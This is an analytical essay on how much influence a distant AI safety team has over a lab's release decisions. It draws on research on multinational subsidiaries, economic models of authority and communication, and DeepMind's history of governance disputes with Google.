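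This is encouraging for a research office, since research is a technological function. It also suggests that an AI safety team's influence depends on whether anyone else in the company can do its work. If the London researchers who found the six-message attack are the only people in the company who know how to run such tests, executives need them before every launch. But the researchers have little leverage beyond their record if a team in San Francisco could repeat the tests in an afternoon. OpenAI's promise that London would own parts of evaluation would therefore matter most if the company didn't also build a second evaluation team at headquarters.

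The survey relied on reports from subsidiaries' own executives, who may exaggerate their part in an acquisition. Causation may also run partly the other way, because a parent that already trusts a subsidiary is likely to give it the most interesting technical work. A subsidiary can also have a say in an acquisition without being able to prevent it.

Technical power can also fade. *Subsidiary Initiative Taking in Multinational Corporations* (Dörrenbächer and Gammelgaard, 2016) describes how this happened to SKF's European subsidiaries, which had long been strong because they dominated their markets, had specialised knowledge and supplied their host countries' armies. After tariffs fell and Japanese competitors arrived, the subsidiaries lost that strength and could no longer prevent headquarters from shrinking them and merging their work into the rest of the company. A safety team whose methods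 become standard software could lose its position in a similar way, and probably much faster.

### Weight and voice

A subsidiary that headquarters doesn't depend on might still get its attention. *Weight versus voice* (Bouquet and Birkinshaw, 2008) used questionnaires and company records to study how 283 subsidiaries got attention from headquarters. It calls a subsidiary's position in the company its weight, which is high if the subsidiary is in a large market or the rest of the company relies on it. Voice is what the subsidiary does to get noticed.

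Both helped. York University's *How Do Small Companies Attract the Attention of Their Corporate Parents?*, a summary of the same line of research, describes two forms of voice. Managers could take initiatives, such as developing a product or entering a market, and they could improve the subsidiary's reputation inside the company. The researchers had also interviewed 50 executives in 30 companies, at headquarters and in subsidiaries. They found that headquarters executives tended to concentrate on the home market and on the foreign markets their competitors were pursuing.

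Initiatives and profile building did most to win headquarters' attention for subsidiaries that were far away and focused on their local markets, plausibly because executives already visit nearby units and know their people, while distant units start with almost no attention. This suggests that a London safety team would benefit from publishing tests that colleagues elsewhere want to use, and from becoming known at headquarters well before it has anything to object to.

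Haq (2017), in *Trapped in a vicious circle*, rejects this hopeful conclusion for subsidiaries with little weight. In his account, such a subsidiary has few direct conversations with headquarters, so its managers don't learn what headquarters cares about. They present their proposals badly, and headquarters turns the proposals down. The subsidiary gains no influence, so its access doesn't improve. Haq concludes that voice is ineffective for the units that need it most.

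Haq's argument is plausible, and it fits an office whose researchers see headquarters only on video calls. But he built it from existing theories and research, without new data, whereas Bouquet and Birkinshaw had measured the effect of voice. Their survey doesn't refute him, though, because voice could have an effect on average across the 283 subsidiaries and still have none for a group at the bottom.

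### Four proposals from France

Dörrenbächer and Gammelgaard studied what happened to particular proposals at the French subsidiaries of six German manufacturers. They interviewed each subsidiary's chief executive once or twice, for about two hours, and checked the answers against company documents and press reports. Four of the subsidiaries had proposed something well beyond their existing role. The researchers counted a subsidiary as strong if it brought in at least a tenth of the company's sales, and checked this against the chief executive's description of its role.

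Headquarters approved the proposals from both strong subsidiaries. One made farm machinery and gave its parent access to the important French market. It developed a self-propelled lawn mower with its own money and went to headquarters only when it needed a costly painting facility. Its chief executive did little lobbying. The other, in chemicals, had large French customers and some worldwide research duties. It got permission to turn a newly acquired French business into one that served all of Europe.

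Both weak subsidiaries failed, although their chief executives tried much harder. One, who ran a small chemical distributor, wanted to buy competitors. He arranged a dinner at which the subsidiary's accountant, by prior agreement, told the parent's chief executive that acquisitions would be the best use of its money, and another at which managers from a different German firm were to recommend acquisitions to his head of marketing. Headquarters let the subsidiary grow on its own but refused the acquisitions. The other weak subsidiary made car parts and had invented a process for using lighter materials. Its chief executive had worked for the company for 18 years and spoke to several senior managers he knew, but he thought they wanted cash in a year and a half rather than three.

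Dörrenbächer and Gammelgaard call issue selling (promoting an issue) a "power of second rank". It works only alongside power the subsidiary already has.

Four cases can't prove this, and the proposals were not equally good. Buying competitors is riskier than finishing work on an existing lawn mower. Managers may also lobby hardest when they expect a refusal, in which case heavy lobbying would be associated with failure even if it improved a proposal's chances. The interviews gave only the subsidiaries' account of each case, though several of the managers had previously worked at headquarters.

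The cases do help with the dispute over voice. The two weak subsidiaries had no trouble getting attention. One manager had the chief executive to dinner and the other had known senior managers for years, so poor communication, which is Haq's explanation, probably wasn't the main reason they failed. The refusals also don't contradict Bouquet and Birkinshaw, who measured attention, not approval. Voice may well get a weak office heard, but the French cases suggest that the office needs something else to move further up the four-step scale of influence.

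At least one subsidiary has delayed a decision by headquarters through argument alone. It argued against the closure of its plant and delayed it by several years, according to 2010 research by Erkama and Vaara that Dörrenbächer and Gammelgaard cite. This case is closer to what a safety researcher wants than any of the French proposals, because the subsidiary was resisting a decision instead of asking for money. However, the plant's staff stood to lose their jobs, and they probably had more time to make their case than a tester gets in the week before a launch.

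A subsidiary's influence also seems to depend on who speaks for it. Earlier research by Gammelgaard found that managers sent abroad by the parent company were much better than local managers at promoting their subsidiary's issues. *Subsidiary power in multinational corporations* (Dörrenbächer and Gammelgaard, 2011) adds that bargaining works when managers get information from headquarters and use it to make their case. *Sowing the seeds of subsidiary influence*, an interview study by Conroy, Collings and Clancy, found that people in subsidiaries had to establish regular contact with decision makers before they could choose whom to approach and how to present an issue. It also warns that overselling can damage a subsidiary's reputation, and that influence is hard to keep as executives and structures change. A London researcher who used to work in San Francisco, and knows which executive worries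 about which risk, would have an advantage over an equally good colleague who has never met the executives.

### How headquarters treats overseas laboratories

Most of the subsidiaries in these surveys sell things, and laboratories may be different. Asakawa and Aoki (2016), in *Informed Headquarters, Legitimized Subsidiary, and Reduced Level of Subsidiary Control*, found that headquarters controls an overseas laboratory less when it believes it knows the laboratory well. A laboratory's good standing made surprisingly little difference. They infer that up-to-date knowledge of a laboratory's work reassures headquarters more than an established good image does.

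This seems to conflict with Andrews's finding that frequent communication goes with less autonomy. Both can be true, because headquarters may learn less about a laboratory from the weekly reports it demands than from a single visit. If Asakawa and Aoki are right, a London team would do better to show San Francisco its current tests than to rely on the reputation it earned from earlier ones.

Knowledge could also help headquarters to get its way. In *Balancing Subsidiary Influence in the Federative MNC*, Andersson, Forsgren and Holm treat a multinational as a federation whose members bargain continually. Using data from 97 subsidiaries in 20 divisions, they examined a subsidiary's network of local business partners and headquarters' knowledge of that network as possible sources of power. A subsidiary's special knowledge gives it less bargaining power once headquarters has it too. A safety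 team can hardly keep its findings to itself, since it has to share them to warn people. It may therefore have more influence if headquarters depends on its skill in finding new faults than if headquarters depends on any one finding.

A laboratory's position can improve a great deal over time. Dividino, Cahen and Berte (2024), in *Multinational R&D decentralization in emerging markets*, studied Volkswagen using data from its headquarters and from the research and development centres of five subsidiaries. The centres in Brazil, Mexico and the Czech Republic began by adapting products from headquarters, then launched new products for local markets, and finally became global research centres. Those in China and India also became global research centres, but they began with work that the company had moved abroad and then developed their own technologies. Dividino and colleagues attribute this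 second path to plentiful, highly qualified and inexpensive staff and to local technological strengths.

In both groups autonomy and influence grew together, so the two do not always conflict. But Volkswagen had chosen to decentralise its research, and the centres gained influence over what the company would develop in future, a subject on which headquarters wanted their ideas. OpenAI's plan to make London its largest research hub outside San Francisco resembles Volkswagen's choice, although London's researchers are expensive. The plan could give them a growing say in how the next model works but no say in when OpenAI releases it.

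### Using the host country's institutions

A foreign office has experience of its host country's rules and customs that headquarters lacks. In *How Subsidiaries Leverage Institutionally Derived Influence in Headquarter Strategy Initiatives*, Padrón-Hernández and Gillmore (2026) studied how subsidiaries use this experience, through case studies of three Nordic multinationals and their long-established subsidiaries in Japan, the United States and Western Europe. The research seems to have grown out of Padron Hernandez (2019), *When International strategy meets local institutions*, a dissertation based on 105 interviews at Tomra, DeLaval and the truck maker AB Volvo. A conference paper by Padrón-Hernández (2020), *Institutionally derived strategic influence of MNC subsidiaries*, compared ten headquarters-subsidiary pairs across three companies.

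When headquarters proposed a new strategy, some subsidiaries cited local conditions as a reason to stay out of it, while others cited much the same conditions as a reason to help shape it. Padrón-Hernández and Gillmore stress that subsidiaries interpreted local institutions for headquarters instead of just passing on facts about them. This gave the subsidiaries room to argue, because people at headquarters found it hard to judge the local situation.

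For a deployment decision, keeping out and getting involved would have very different effects. A London office that persuaded headquarters in San Francisco to leave Britain out of a launch would protect British users for a while, but the model would still be on sale everywhere else, and an attacker in another country could use it against the hospital in the six-message example. To affect the whole release, the office would have to get involved in it. It might tell headquarters how British regulators or hospitals were likely to respond, and argue that a safeguard built for them should apply everywhere. The force of that argument depends on what the host country can legally do to the company.

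Local institutions that could help a subsidiary bargain with headquarters may also give headquarters a reason to tighten control. Gooderham and co-authors argue that large differences in employment protection between the home and host countries make headquarters more likely to control a subsidiary's personnel policies, because the two sides think differently. They expect strong unions in the subsidiary to increase this effect. The Nordic subsidiaries were also long established, and headquarters might not listen as readily to a new office.

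### What carries over to AI safety teams

The finding about technical dependence probably applies best to AI labs. It rests on the largest survey of influence cited here, and executives in any industry listen to people whose work they need and can't easily get elsewhere. DeepMind presumably has more of this influence inside Google than a newer satellite office has in its company. The distinction between attention and approval should also apply to AI labs, and knowing people at headquarters before a dispute begins should help there too.

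Other parts of the comparison fit less well. The French managers were offering their parent companies a chance to make money, while a safety researcher who asks for a delay wants the company to lose money immediately to prevent a harm that may never happen. The maker of farm machinery could also develop its mower quietly and show headquarters something that worked. A safety team can do the same with a filter, but it can't postpone a launch by itself to show that postponing was wise. This is another reason to expect more success with safeguards than with delays.

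Dörrenbächer and Gammelgaard mention one source of power that suits safety work. Earlier research suggested that even a minor subsidiary can become powerful if it can prevent a crisis in its parent's legitimacy, meaning the public's acceptance of what the company does. A safety team that warns of an attack on a hospital is also warning of such a crisis. But the value of a warning is easiest to see after something has gone wrong, so a team may have the most influence over the launch that follows an accident.

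It is also doubtful whether a London safety team counts as a subsidiary in the sense of these studies. The researchers mostly questioned the heads of whole subsidiaries, who run a business and can speak for it. A safety researcher in London probably reports to a safety or research manager at headquarters, while the head of the London office may be responsible for sales and want the launch to go ahead. The team could then have a lot of influence through its own managers even if the office has very little, or the reverse. A research team also has no sales, so sales are a poor measure of its weight.

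None of these studies measured whether a subsidiary could stop its parent from launching a product. They cover new products, budgets, acquisitions and the division of work between units, which the two sides can negotiate for months and reopen the next year. An office trying to veto a launch has to succeed on a particular day, against people who have already decided. Even for ordinary business decisions, *Subsidiary strategy in the modern multinational* (2026), a review of the field, calls for research that follows subsidiaries over time to explain how they build influence. A similar study of AI companies would follow every objection from a satellite office through several launches and compare it with similar objections from headquarters staff, but only the companies have those records.

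## Why might a warning count for less when it comes from far away?

Even if the London researcher's report on the six messages reaches the right executive in San Francisco with several days to spare, the executive still has to decide how much weight to give it. Economic models of authority suggest that a warning counts for less when executives at headquarters have other sources of information or doubt the sender's judgment or motives. Distance tends to increase those doubts, but it can also make executives more dependent on the people who ran the test.

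### Who decides when headquarters doesn't know the facts

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models the difference between formal and real authority mathematically. A boss and a subordinate can carry out one of several projects, or none, and at first neither knows what any project is worth. Each tries to find out and learns either everything or nothing. The boss has formal authority, so if she learns the facts, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the subordinate recommends. If only he learns them, she accepts his proposal, because it will probably suit her well enough and a blind choice could be disastrous. If neither learns anything, they do nothing.

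Let E be the probability that headquarters learns the facts itself, and e the probability that the distant team does. The team's view determines the decision only if the team knows the facts and headquarters doesn't, which has probability (1 − E)e. Suppose e = 0.6. If E = 0.3, the team's view determines the decision with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. If E rises to 0.7, that probability falls to 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, so the team loses more than half its influence even though it is just as likely to learn the facts.

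The loss may be larger still, because in the model a subordinate makes less effort when the boss is more likely to overrule him. If the burden of effort rises with its square, a common simplifying assumption, the same team's e would fall from 0.6 to about 0.26, and its view would decide only about 8% of the time. Safety researchers may care too much about harm to work less hard, but they might well move to work that somebody uses.

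The formula doesn't include distance. If anything, distance should make it harder for headquarters to learn the facts behind a London test, which lowers E and gives the London team more real authority. As in the surveys of subsidiaries, the team would lose more influence by being easy to replace than by being eight time zones away.

### Where the model fits a safety warning badly

In Aghion and Tirole's model, subordinates gain real authority when decisions are urgent, because the boss has no time to investigate and approves what they propose. The subordinate in the model proposes a project, and nothing happens without a proposal. But a week before a launch, the product team has proposed the plan, and the safety researcher is asking the executive not to go ahead with it. An executive in a hurry approves the plan, so urgency gives real authority to the people who want to launch. This probably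 happened when OpenAI's testers had one week to evaluate GPT-4o.

The model also assumes that accepting the subordinate's favourite project never costs the boss money, but in practice a delay usually does. It assumes too that an investigation reveals everything or nothing, while safety tests almost always reveal something in between.

A variant that Aghion and Tirole describe in a footnote fits better. In it, one of the possible projects would lose the boss money, and she doesn't know which. She can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate gives her evidence that rules the bad one out. OpenAI reasoned much the same way when it slowed its work on Astra.

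The variant works only with what Aghion and Tirole call hard information, which the other side can check. Soft information is a suggestion the boss has to take on trust. The six-message attack is hard information, since anyone in San Francisco can send the same messages and read the answers. The researcher's opinion that criminals will soon discover the attack is soft, and the decision to delay may depend mostly on that opinion.

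### One warning, two reputations

A made-up example shows how much trust in a distant team can matter. Headquarters thinks a new model has a 2% chance of causing serious harm, and it delays a launch if the chance is above 10%. Then the London team warns that the model is dangerous. In the first case, headquarters believes the team warns about 80% of dangerous models (its hit rate) and 10% of safe ones (its false alarm rate). In the second, it believes the figures are 50% and 20%. The table applies these beliefs to 1,000 imaginary models, of which 20 are dangerous.

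| | Trusted team | Doubted team |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about the 20 dangerous models | 16 | 10 |
| Warnings about the 980 safe models | 98 | 196 |
| Chance of harm after a warning | 16 in 114, about 14% | 10 in 206, about 5% |
| Decision | Delay | Launch |

To raise headquarters' estimate of the chance of harm from 2% to more than 10%, a warning must be at least 5.4 times as likely to be given about a dangerous model as about a safe one. Headquarters believes this ratio is 8 for the team it trusts and 2.5 for the team it doubts, so the same warning would raise the estimate above 10% only if it came from the trusted team.

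How much a warning counts depends a lot on how often headquarters thinks the team raises false alarms. If headquarters thought that the trusted team's false alarm rate was 15% instead of 10%, the chance of harm after a warning would be just under 10%, and the launch would go ahead. If two doubted teams independently gave warnings, the chance would rise to about 11%, just enough for a delay. It might therefore help the London researcher to ask someone in San Francisco to look for the same weakness by a different method.

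Headquarters may be right to doubt a team. If the London team really does raise the alarm about one safe model in five, launching despite its warning is correct by the company's own standard. Overriding the team is a mistake only if the executives doubt it for a poor reason, such as never having met its members.

The 10% threshold matters just as much as the team's reputation. It makes sense if the harm would be about ten times as bad as a delay that prevents it. If the harm would be a hundred times as bad, the threshold should be 1%, and the company should have waited even before the London team raised its warning. People who argue about whether the London tests are reliable may actually disagree about how bad the harm would be.

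### Why different interests make a message vaguer

So far this section has assumed that the team reports honestly. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied what happens when a better-informed sender wants something slightly different from the person who decides. The sender reveals only roughly what they know. For example, they might report that a risk lies in a broad range without giving the figure.

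Suppose that the London team would delay a launch at a 3% chance of harm, while headquarters would delay only at 10%. If headquarters believed London's figures, a team that had found a 5% chance would be tempted to report 12%. Headquarters knows this, so it stops trusting exact figures. It can rely only on broad messages such as "fine" or "worrying", which the team has less to gain by exaggerating. Headquarters also distrusts an honest team's exact figures, because it can't tell that team from one that exaggerates. Crawford and Sobel also showed that messages can carry more detail as the two sides' preferences become more similar.

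This applies to claims that carry no penalty if false and that nobody can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts them with models in which people can withhold information but can't lie, because the other side can verify what they say. Headquarters can verify a working attack. A London team whose motives headquarters distrusts should therefore send the six messages themselves, with instructions for repeating the test, and rely as little as possible on its own estimate of the risk.

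Distance doesn't obviously make interests differ. Researchers in both cities may own shares in the same company and want it to do well. But people in San Francisco see more of the colleagues who have worked for a year on the launch, and people in London may see more of British officials and academics. Executives may also assume that a distant team has its own agenda, and in these models that assumption is enough to make the team's messages less useful.

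### When delegating beats listening

If advice loses so much detail on the way, headquarters might do better to let the better-informed team decide. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that it should, as long as the conflict of interest isn't too large compared with headquarters' own uncertainty. A London team with the power to decide would be a little too cautious for headquarters' taste, but it would use everything it knew, including details that would be lost if it could only advise. When interests differ only slightly, losing those details hurts headquarters more than the extra caution does.

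Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes headquarters worse off unless the conflict is extreme, presumably because a team that expects a veto tailors its proposals again. In some cases headquarters does best by delegating to an intermediary. This might be a safety officer who cares more about harm than the product managers do, but more about the business than the London testers do, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer may come close.

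Deimen and Szalay (2017) reached a different result by letting the expert choose what to learn. An expert with the power to decide learns whatever serves his own preferences, but one who has to persuade a decision-maker may choose to learn things that are equally useful to both, since the decision-maker would discount anything else. In those cases, the decision-maker does better to listen to the expert than to delegate the decision to him. By this reasoning, a London team that needs agreement from executives in San Francisco has a reason to test for the dangers those executives worry about, as well as those its own members find interesting. But it may neglect dangers the executives haven't thought of.

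Companies also need their decisions to fit together. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) models two divisions whose managers each know their own local conditions and care most about their own profits. The managers can either report to headquarters, which makes both decisions, or talk to each other and decide separately. As coordination becomes more important, headquarters pays less attention to local conditions and imposes a compromise. The managers expect this and exaggerate more, so their reports become less informative. When they decide for themselves, the growing need to coordinate makes them listen to each other, because a clash would reduce both divisions' profits. Separate decisions can therefore work better even when coordination is extremely important, provided that the managers' interests are close enough and the divisions don't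 differ too much in size.

An AI release meets these conditions poorly. The London office is much smaller than the San Francisco office, and a public release is largely one decision for the whole world, so the two offices can't make it separately. The incentive to exaggerate still applies, because an office that expects headquarters to split the difference has a reason to ask for a month's delay when it wants two weeks.

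The point about direct communication between divisions may be more useful. In 1923 Alfred Sloan, the long-time president of General Motors, set up a committee for engineers from the company's largely independent divisions to share ideas. According to Alonso and colleagues, it worked mainly as a study group and took no authority away from the divisions' managers, though it sometimes approved a new device or recommended an engineering policy. A London tester who knows the engineers in San Francisco could report the six-message fault directly to the person able to fix it, who has less reason than an executive to ask what the London office wants.

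Headquarters is unlikely to delegate a major release, even if delegating would serve it well. Aghion and Tirole predict that bosses keep the decisions that matter most to them and those that affect the rest of the firm. They observe that companies have traditionally handled advertising and union bargaining centrally and left purchasing and manufacturing to divisions. A launch that could damage the whole company's reputation belongs with the first group. Headquarters can more easily delegate a decision that it can later reverse at some loss. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for unexplained security alarms works roughly this way.

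### What studies of distance inside firms found

None of these models includes distance. Testing whether distance itself matters is difficult because companies choose where to put their offices and may keep the most important ones nearby. Giroud (2013), in *Proximity and Investment*, got around this by using new airline routes. For example, when Northwest Airlines opened a hub in Memphis in 1986, a plant there with its headquarters in Boston became easier to visit, although neither had moved. Giroud compared such plants with others that had no new connection, controlling for changes in the local economy and in each firm.

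The data covered American manufacturing from 1977 to 2005 and included 10,533 plants that gained a faster route to headquarters. Investment in those plants rose by 8% to 9%, and their productivity rose by 1.3% to 1.4%. The increase in investment came six to twelve months after the new route opened and not before it, which makes it less likely that growing plants had attracted the flights. Where the new route saved more than two hours each way, investment rose by 15%.

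The effect on investment was at least twice as strong in firms whose headquarters staff had many plants, or long distances, to cover. It was less than half as strong after 1995 as before 1986, plausibly because of email, the internet and video calls. Busy executives seem to neglect what they can't easily visit, but much less than they used to. The later figure is the better guide for London, because an AI company's staff can share a test result in seconds.

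More attention from headquarters can also hurt a branch. Chauvin, Chauvin and Chaves (2025), in *Connectivity and Misallocation in Multi-Unit Firms*, used the same method on 3,938 Brazilian firms and got nearly the opposite result. A new direct flight to headquarters reduced a branch's chance of surviving the next year by 12.6 percentage points, from an average of about 95%. Surviving branches employed 7.5% fewer production workers. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that closer supervision exposed branches that had hired too many people, and that headquarters could now serve some nearby markets directly. They also cite French research in which high-speed rail led companies to move support jobs back to headquarters.

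Together, the flight studies suggest that headquarters is more likely to act on what it sees when an office is closer. If a London safety team became easier to supervise, it might win more support, or it might lose its testing work to San Francisco.

Landier, Nair and Wulf (2007), in *Trade-offs in Staying Close*, studied whom executives protect, using data on the divisions of more than 250 large American companies from 1986 to 1999. Divisions in the same state as headquarters were 3.5% less likely to have a layoff, defined as a loss of 50 or more employees in a year, after allowing for size, sales growth and other differences. In a separate set of 12,783 business unit sales, companies tended to sell distant units first. About half of home-state sales followed a sale elsewhere, while only a quarter of sales elsewhere followed one in the home state. *Staying Home or Moving Away?* (Abraham,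 Goesaert and Konings, 2014) found a similar pattern in multinationals, where affiliates far from headquarters were more likely to shrink or lost more jobs.

Landier and colleagues found two reasons for the favouritism. It was stronger in industries that rely on soft information, which is hard to convey over a distance because its value depends on whether the listener trusts the person giving it. But it appeared only where headquarters was in a county with fewer than about 800,000 people, which suggests that executives also dislike sacking people they might meet outside work. San Francisco has roughly that many people, so it could fall on either side of the threshold. A researcher in London might reasonably feel easier to sack than a colleague at headquarters, and might keep quiet to avoid annoying the executives.

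These studies compare plants, branches and divisions, but research on individual office workers is closer to the London case. In *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026) studied software engineers at a large American company from 2019 to 2024, using office closures and later orders to return. Sitting near teammates increased the feedback engineers received on their code by 18.3% and improved its quality, mostly for younger and newer staff. *How Close?*, an INSEAD working paper, followed pairs of colleagues at a drug company before and after two offices moved. Greater distance was associated with less effective collaboration, partly because people talked less often but more because they felt less close. Having a tightly connected set of colleagues around them mattered more for pairs who had moved farther apart. A London researcher who seldom sees an executive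 may therefore benefit a good deal from someone they both know.

Time zones add a separate difficulty, because normal working hours in London and San Francisco hardly overlap. *Working Around the Clock* argues that employees can make up for this by moving conversations outside working hours, depending on how much their tasks require it and whether they are free to do so. If so, a warning may get a better hearing when it comes from a researcher who can take a call at ten at night than from an equally good researcher who is putting children to bed.

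None of these studies measured whether executives believed a warning. They make it plausible that a safety team loses some attention and trust when it is far away, but they can't show that distance leads executives to treat an 80% hit rate as if it were 50%.

### The case for deciding at headquarters

A lab has good reasons not to let every office with a serious worry stop a launch. Suppose five offices can each veto a release, and each wrongly objects to 10% of safe models. If their mistakes are independent, at least one office will block a safe model about 41% of the time. Headquarters can compare the five reports and apply one standard to all. It may also know things that London doesn't, such as a fix already under way or a similar fault that turned out to be harmless. The same model is sold in many countries, so a different standard in each office would protect some users and leave others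 exposed.

A single named executive is also easier to hold responsible than several offices. If London, Zurich and San Francisco all had to approve a release, each could assume that the others had checked it properly. Aghion and Tirole find a similar problem when several bosses share a project's profits. Each has less reason to investigate, and total checking can fall, though it may rise if checking becomes very burdensome for any one of them. A single executive can still consider London's advice, and is easier to hold responsible if the company records it.

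Distance may also protect the researchers' judgment. It is probably harder to object to a launch like GPT-4o's when the people planning the launch party sit at the next desk. Landier and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They found that companies' shares beat the market by an average of 1.66% on the day they announced the sale of a unit in their home state, compared with 0.94% for a distant unit. They take this as a sign that executives had been too slow to make painful decisions about people close to them. Testers may find it similarly hard to criticise the work of colleagues they sit near.

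People can also do better work when they are left alone. In Aghion and Tirole's model, subordinates investigate more when the boss interferes less, and Emanuel and colleagues found that experienced engineers wrote less code when they sat near their teammates. A senior tester in London might therefore find faults that a colleague in San Francisco, with more meetings and a launch team nearby, would miss. Distance only partly shields the London staff from launch pressure, because they still receive deadlines by email and their share awards give them a stake in the launch. It also helps them find faults more than it helps them be believed. A company could get some of the benefits of both distance and proximity by leaving the tests to the distant team and sending one of its members to San Francisco when the executives meet to decide.

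## Could DeepMind in London limit what Google did with its AI?

For years, DeepMind's leaders tried to get a board that could overrule Google on the use of their technology. Google refused, even though DeepMind had a stronger bargaining position than any newer AI office in London has had. In 2026, Google let the US military use its models for any lawful purpose, although hundreds of employees objected. DeepMind's caution seems to have affected how Google released some models, but there is no well-documented case of the London office stopping a release that headquarters wanted.

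### An ethics board that met once

When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, Google promised them an ethics board to oversee how it used DeepMind's technology. Alex Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* quotes Demis Hassabis as saying that the sale agreement ruled out any military or intelligence use of the technology.

According to *The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby's (2026) biography of Hassabis, the board met only once, in 2015. Elon Musk hosted the meeting at his rocket company, SpaceX, and before the end of the year he had helped found OpenAI as a competitor to Google. Outside members for such a board are hard to find because people who know enough about AI to judge a laboratory's work often have their own plans in the field. Google had little reason to show its research to a future rival.

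Both promises were also hard to enforce. The founders could refuse to sell before the deal, but afterwards Google owned the company it had made the promises to and employed the people most likely to complain. They might have been able to sue as former shareholders, but doing so would probably have ended their influence over Google's AI.

### Project Mario

The founders then tried to get formal authority over their technology. Under a plan code-named Project Mario, DeepMind would have had a board with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independent members. The talks got as far as a term sheet, which lists a deal's main terms before lawyers write the contract.

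If such a board decided by simple majority, a decision would need five of the nine votes. When DeepMind's members and Alphabet's members disagreed, each side would need the votes of two of the three outsiders to win. The London researcher who found the six-message attack couldn't have stopped a release by convincing only DeepMind's leaders, but Alphabet couldn't have ignored those leaders either.

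The nine-seat board's power to check Google would therefore have depended heavily on who appointed the three outsiders. Suppose each outsider, voting independently, had a 70% chance of siding with DeepMind in a dispute. DeepMind would then win about 78% of disputes. If the chance were 30%, it would win about 22%.

According to Mallaby, DeepMind's leaders also had a $5 billion plan to leave Google if it refused. At the rate Alphabet companies paid DeepMind's legal entity in 2024, that money would last about three years, though it would have lasted longer when the plan was made because the laboratory was smaller. But Google owned the existing code and the computers, so a new company would have had to start again with whichever researchers followed.

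Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, rejected the plan for the board. DeepMind told its staff in April 2021 that Google had ended the talks, The Wall Street Journal reported the following month. Google had reason to refuse, since it paid for the research and the board could have stopped it from using the results. Aghion and Tirole's model of authority predicts that a boss will keep this sort of decision. DeepMind had the rare technical skill that gave subsidiaries influence in Mudambi and colleagues' survey, but it depended on Google for money and computing at least as much as Google depended on it.

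Hassabis told his biographer that he had at first wanted to ensure safety in a "trustless" way, one that didn't rely on anyone's good character. He later decided to build trust with Google's leaders instead, so that he could take part in the discussion when a safety question came up. He also doubted that a governance board would do the right thing in a crisis.

His doubt is reasonable, because board members can be badly informed or give way under pressure. But a single executive involved in the decisions is under the same pressure, and he also has shares in the company and colleagues he doesn't want to disappoint. Turner makes this argument and adds that outsiders can't see what the executive asked for or whether he got it. Hassabis may have been right to prefer trust, but he came to that view after Google had refused him the board.

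### The merger with Google Brain

In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its AI research group, and made Hassabis chief executive of the combined laboratory. DeepMind lost much of its autonomy because it now had to build Google's main product, the Gemini models. But its leaders probably gained influence, because they were in charge of the models Google most wanted to release. The overseas laboratories in the Volkswagen study gained autonomy and influence together, whereas DeepMind seems to have gained influence by losing autonomy.

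The merger also made the 2014 promise much harder to keep. While DeepMind was a separate laboratory, Google could keep the promise and still sell its other technology to armies. Once the merged laboratory was making Gemini, Google could not have sold its best model to any military customer without breaking the promise.

For a while Google had a wider rule of its own in its 2018 AI principles, which ruled out surveillance that violated international norms and weapons whose main purpose was to injure people. In the same year DeepMind and Hassabis signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human control. Jeff Dean, a senior Google engineer who later became its chief scientist, also signed the pledge.

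Some staff thought Google was drifting from these commitments. In May 2024, about 200 people at DeepMind signed a letter asking Google to end its military contracts, according to Time magazine, but Google did not end them. On 4 February 2025, Hassabis co-wrote the announcement of new principles, which no longer prohibited weapons and surveillance work. He later said in an interview that nothing had changed about the principles. He may have meant that Google would still weigh benefits against harms in each case. If so, a researcher who objected to a contract now had to show that Google had weighed them badly, whereas under the old principles it would have been enough to show that the contract was for a prohibited use.

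### A counter-proposal to the Pentagon

The next dispute began in early 2026, when the Pentagon pressed AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused, and the government designated it a supply-chain risk. Turner, a research scientist on DeepMind's safety team, expected Google to accept the demand and set out to prevent that.

He was based in the San Francisco area, close enough for a friend to drive him to Google's headquarters in Mountain View for lunch. His campaign is therefore close to a test of whether a safety researcher near headquarters has more influence than one in London.

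Turner thought Google could replace a hundred ordinary engineers but not a few of its most valuable people, and that one of them might be enough. He chose Dean, Google's thirtieth employee, who was helping lead Gemini. He posted in an internal discussion channel, noted which colleagues reacted with approval, and privately asked those colleagues to sign a petition to Dean. About 250 people signed within a day or two.

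Part of the plan worked in March, when Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic's case against the Pentagon, which put a Google executive publicly on the side of a competitor. Turner had introduced him to the brief and recruited eight of the 18 DeepMind signatories. The New York Times reported that month that the signatures added to some officials' worries that Google might later back out of a contract. The protest may therefore have made the government hesitate more than it did Google.

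Meanwhile senior managers told Turner not to worry, because Google's leaders cared about the same issues and wouldn't sign. He sent several of these managers a memo arguing that Google would sign, but doesn't think he persuaded anyone. Anyone who objects early runs this risk, because managers can say there is nothing to object to until the company has decided, and once it has signed it may be too late.

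Turner took vacation days to write a 25-page counter-proposal, which Google could have offered to the Pentagon and used to supervise its own contracts. It combined limits on what the military could do with a review body inside Google:

- **Limits on use.** The contract would forbid AI to choose targets without human control or to build profiles of people indiscriminately, while allowing uses such as missile defence.
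- **Seven seats.** The chief scientist would appoint the reviewers, with two seats for Google Cloud, the division that sells to the government.
- **Short delays.** The body could hold up a contract for ten days at most.
- **Disclosure.** Google's leaders could overrule the body, but a yearly report to all AI employees would reveal that they had.

This proposal was far more modest than Project Mario. The body could advise and briefly delay but not refuse. Turner hoped to make overruling it embarrassing, and he included some less important demands for Google's negotiators to bargain away. He said experts in military and surveillance law praised the result.

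Dean did not take up the suggestion that he lead the body. On 1 April Turner sent the proposal directly to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They sent him to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but told him not to expect an answer for months. Turner pointed out that the Pentagon had set a July deadline and offered to fly to London to answer questions, but he got no reply.

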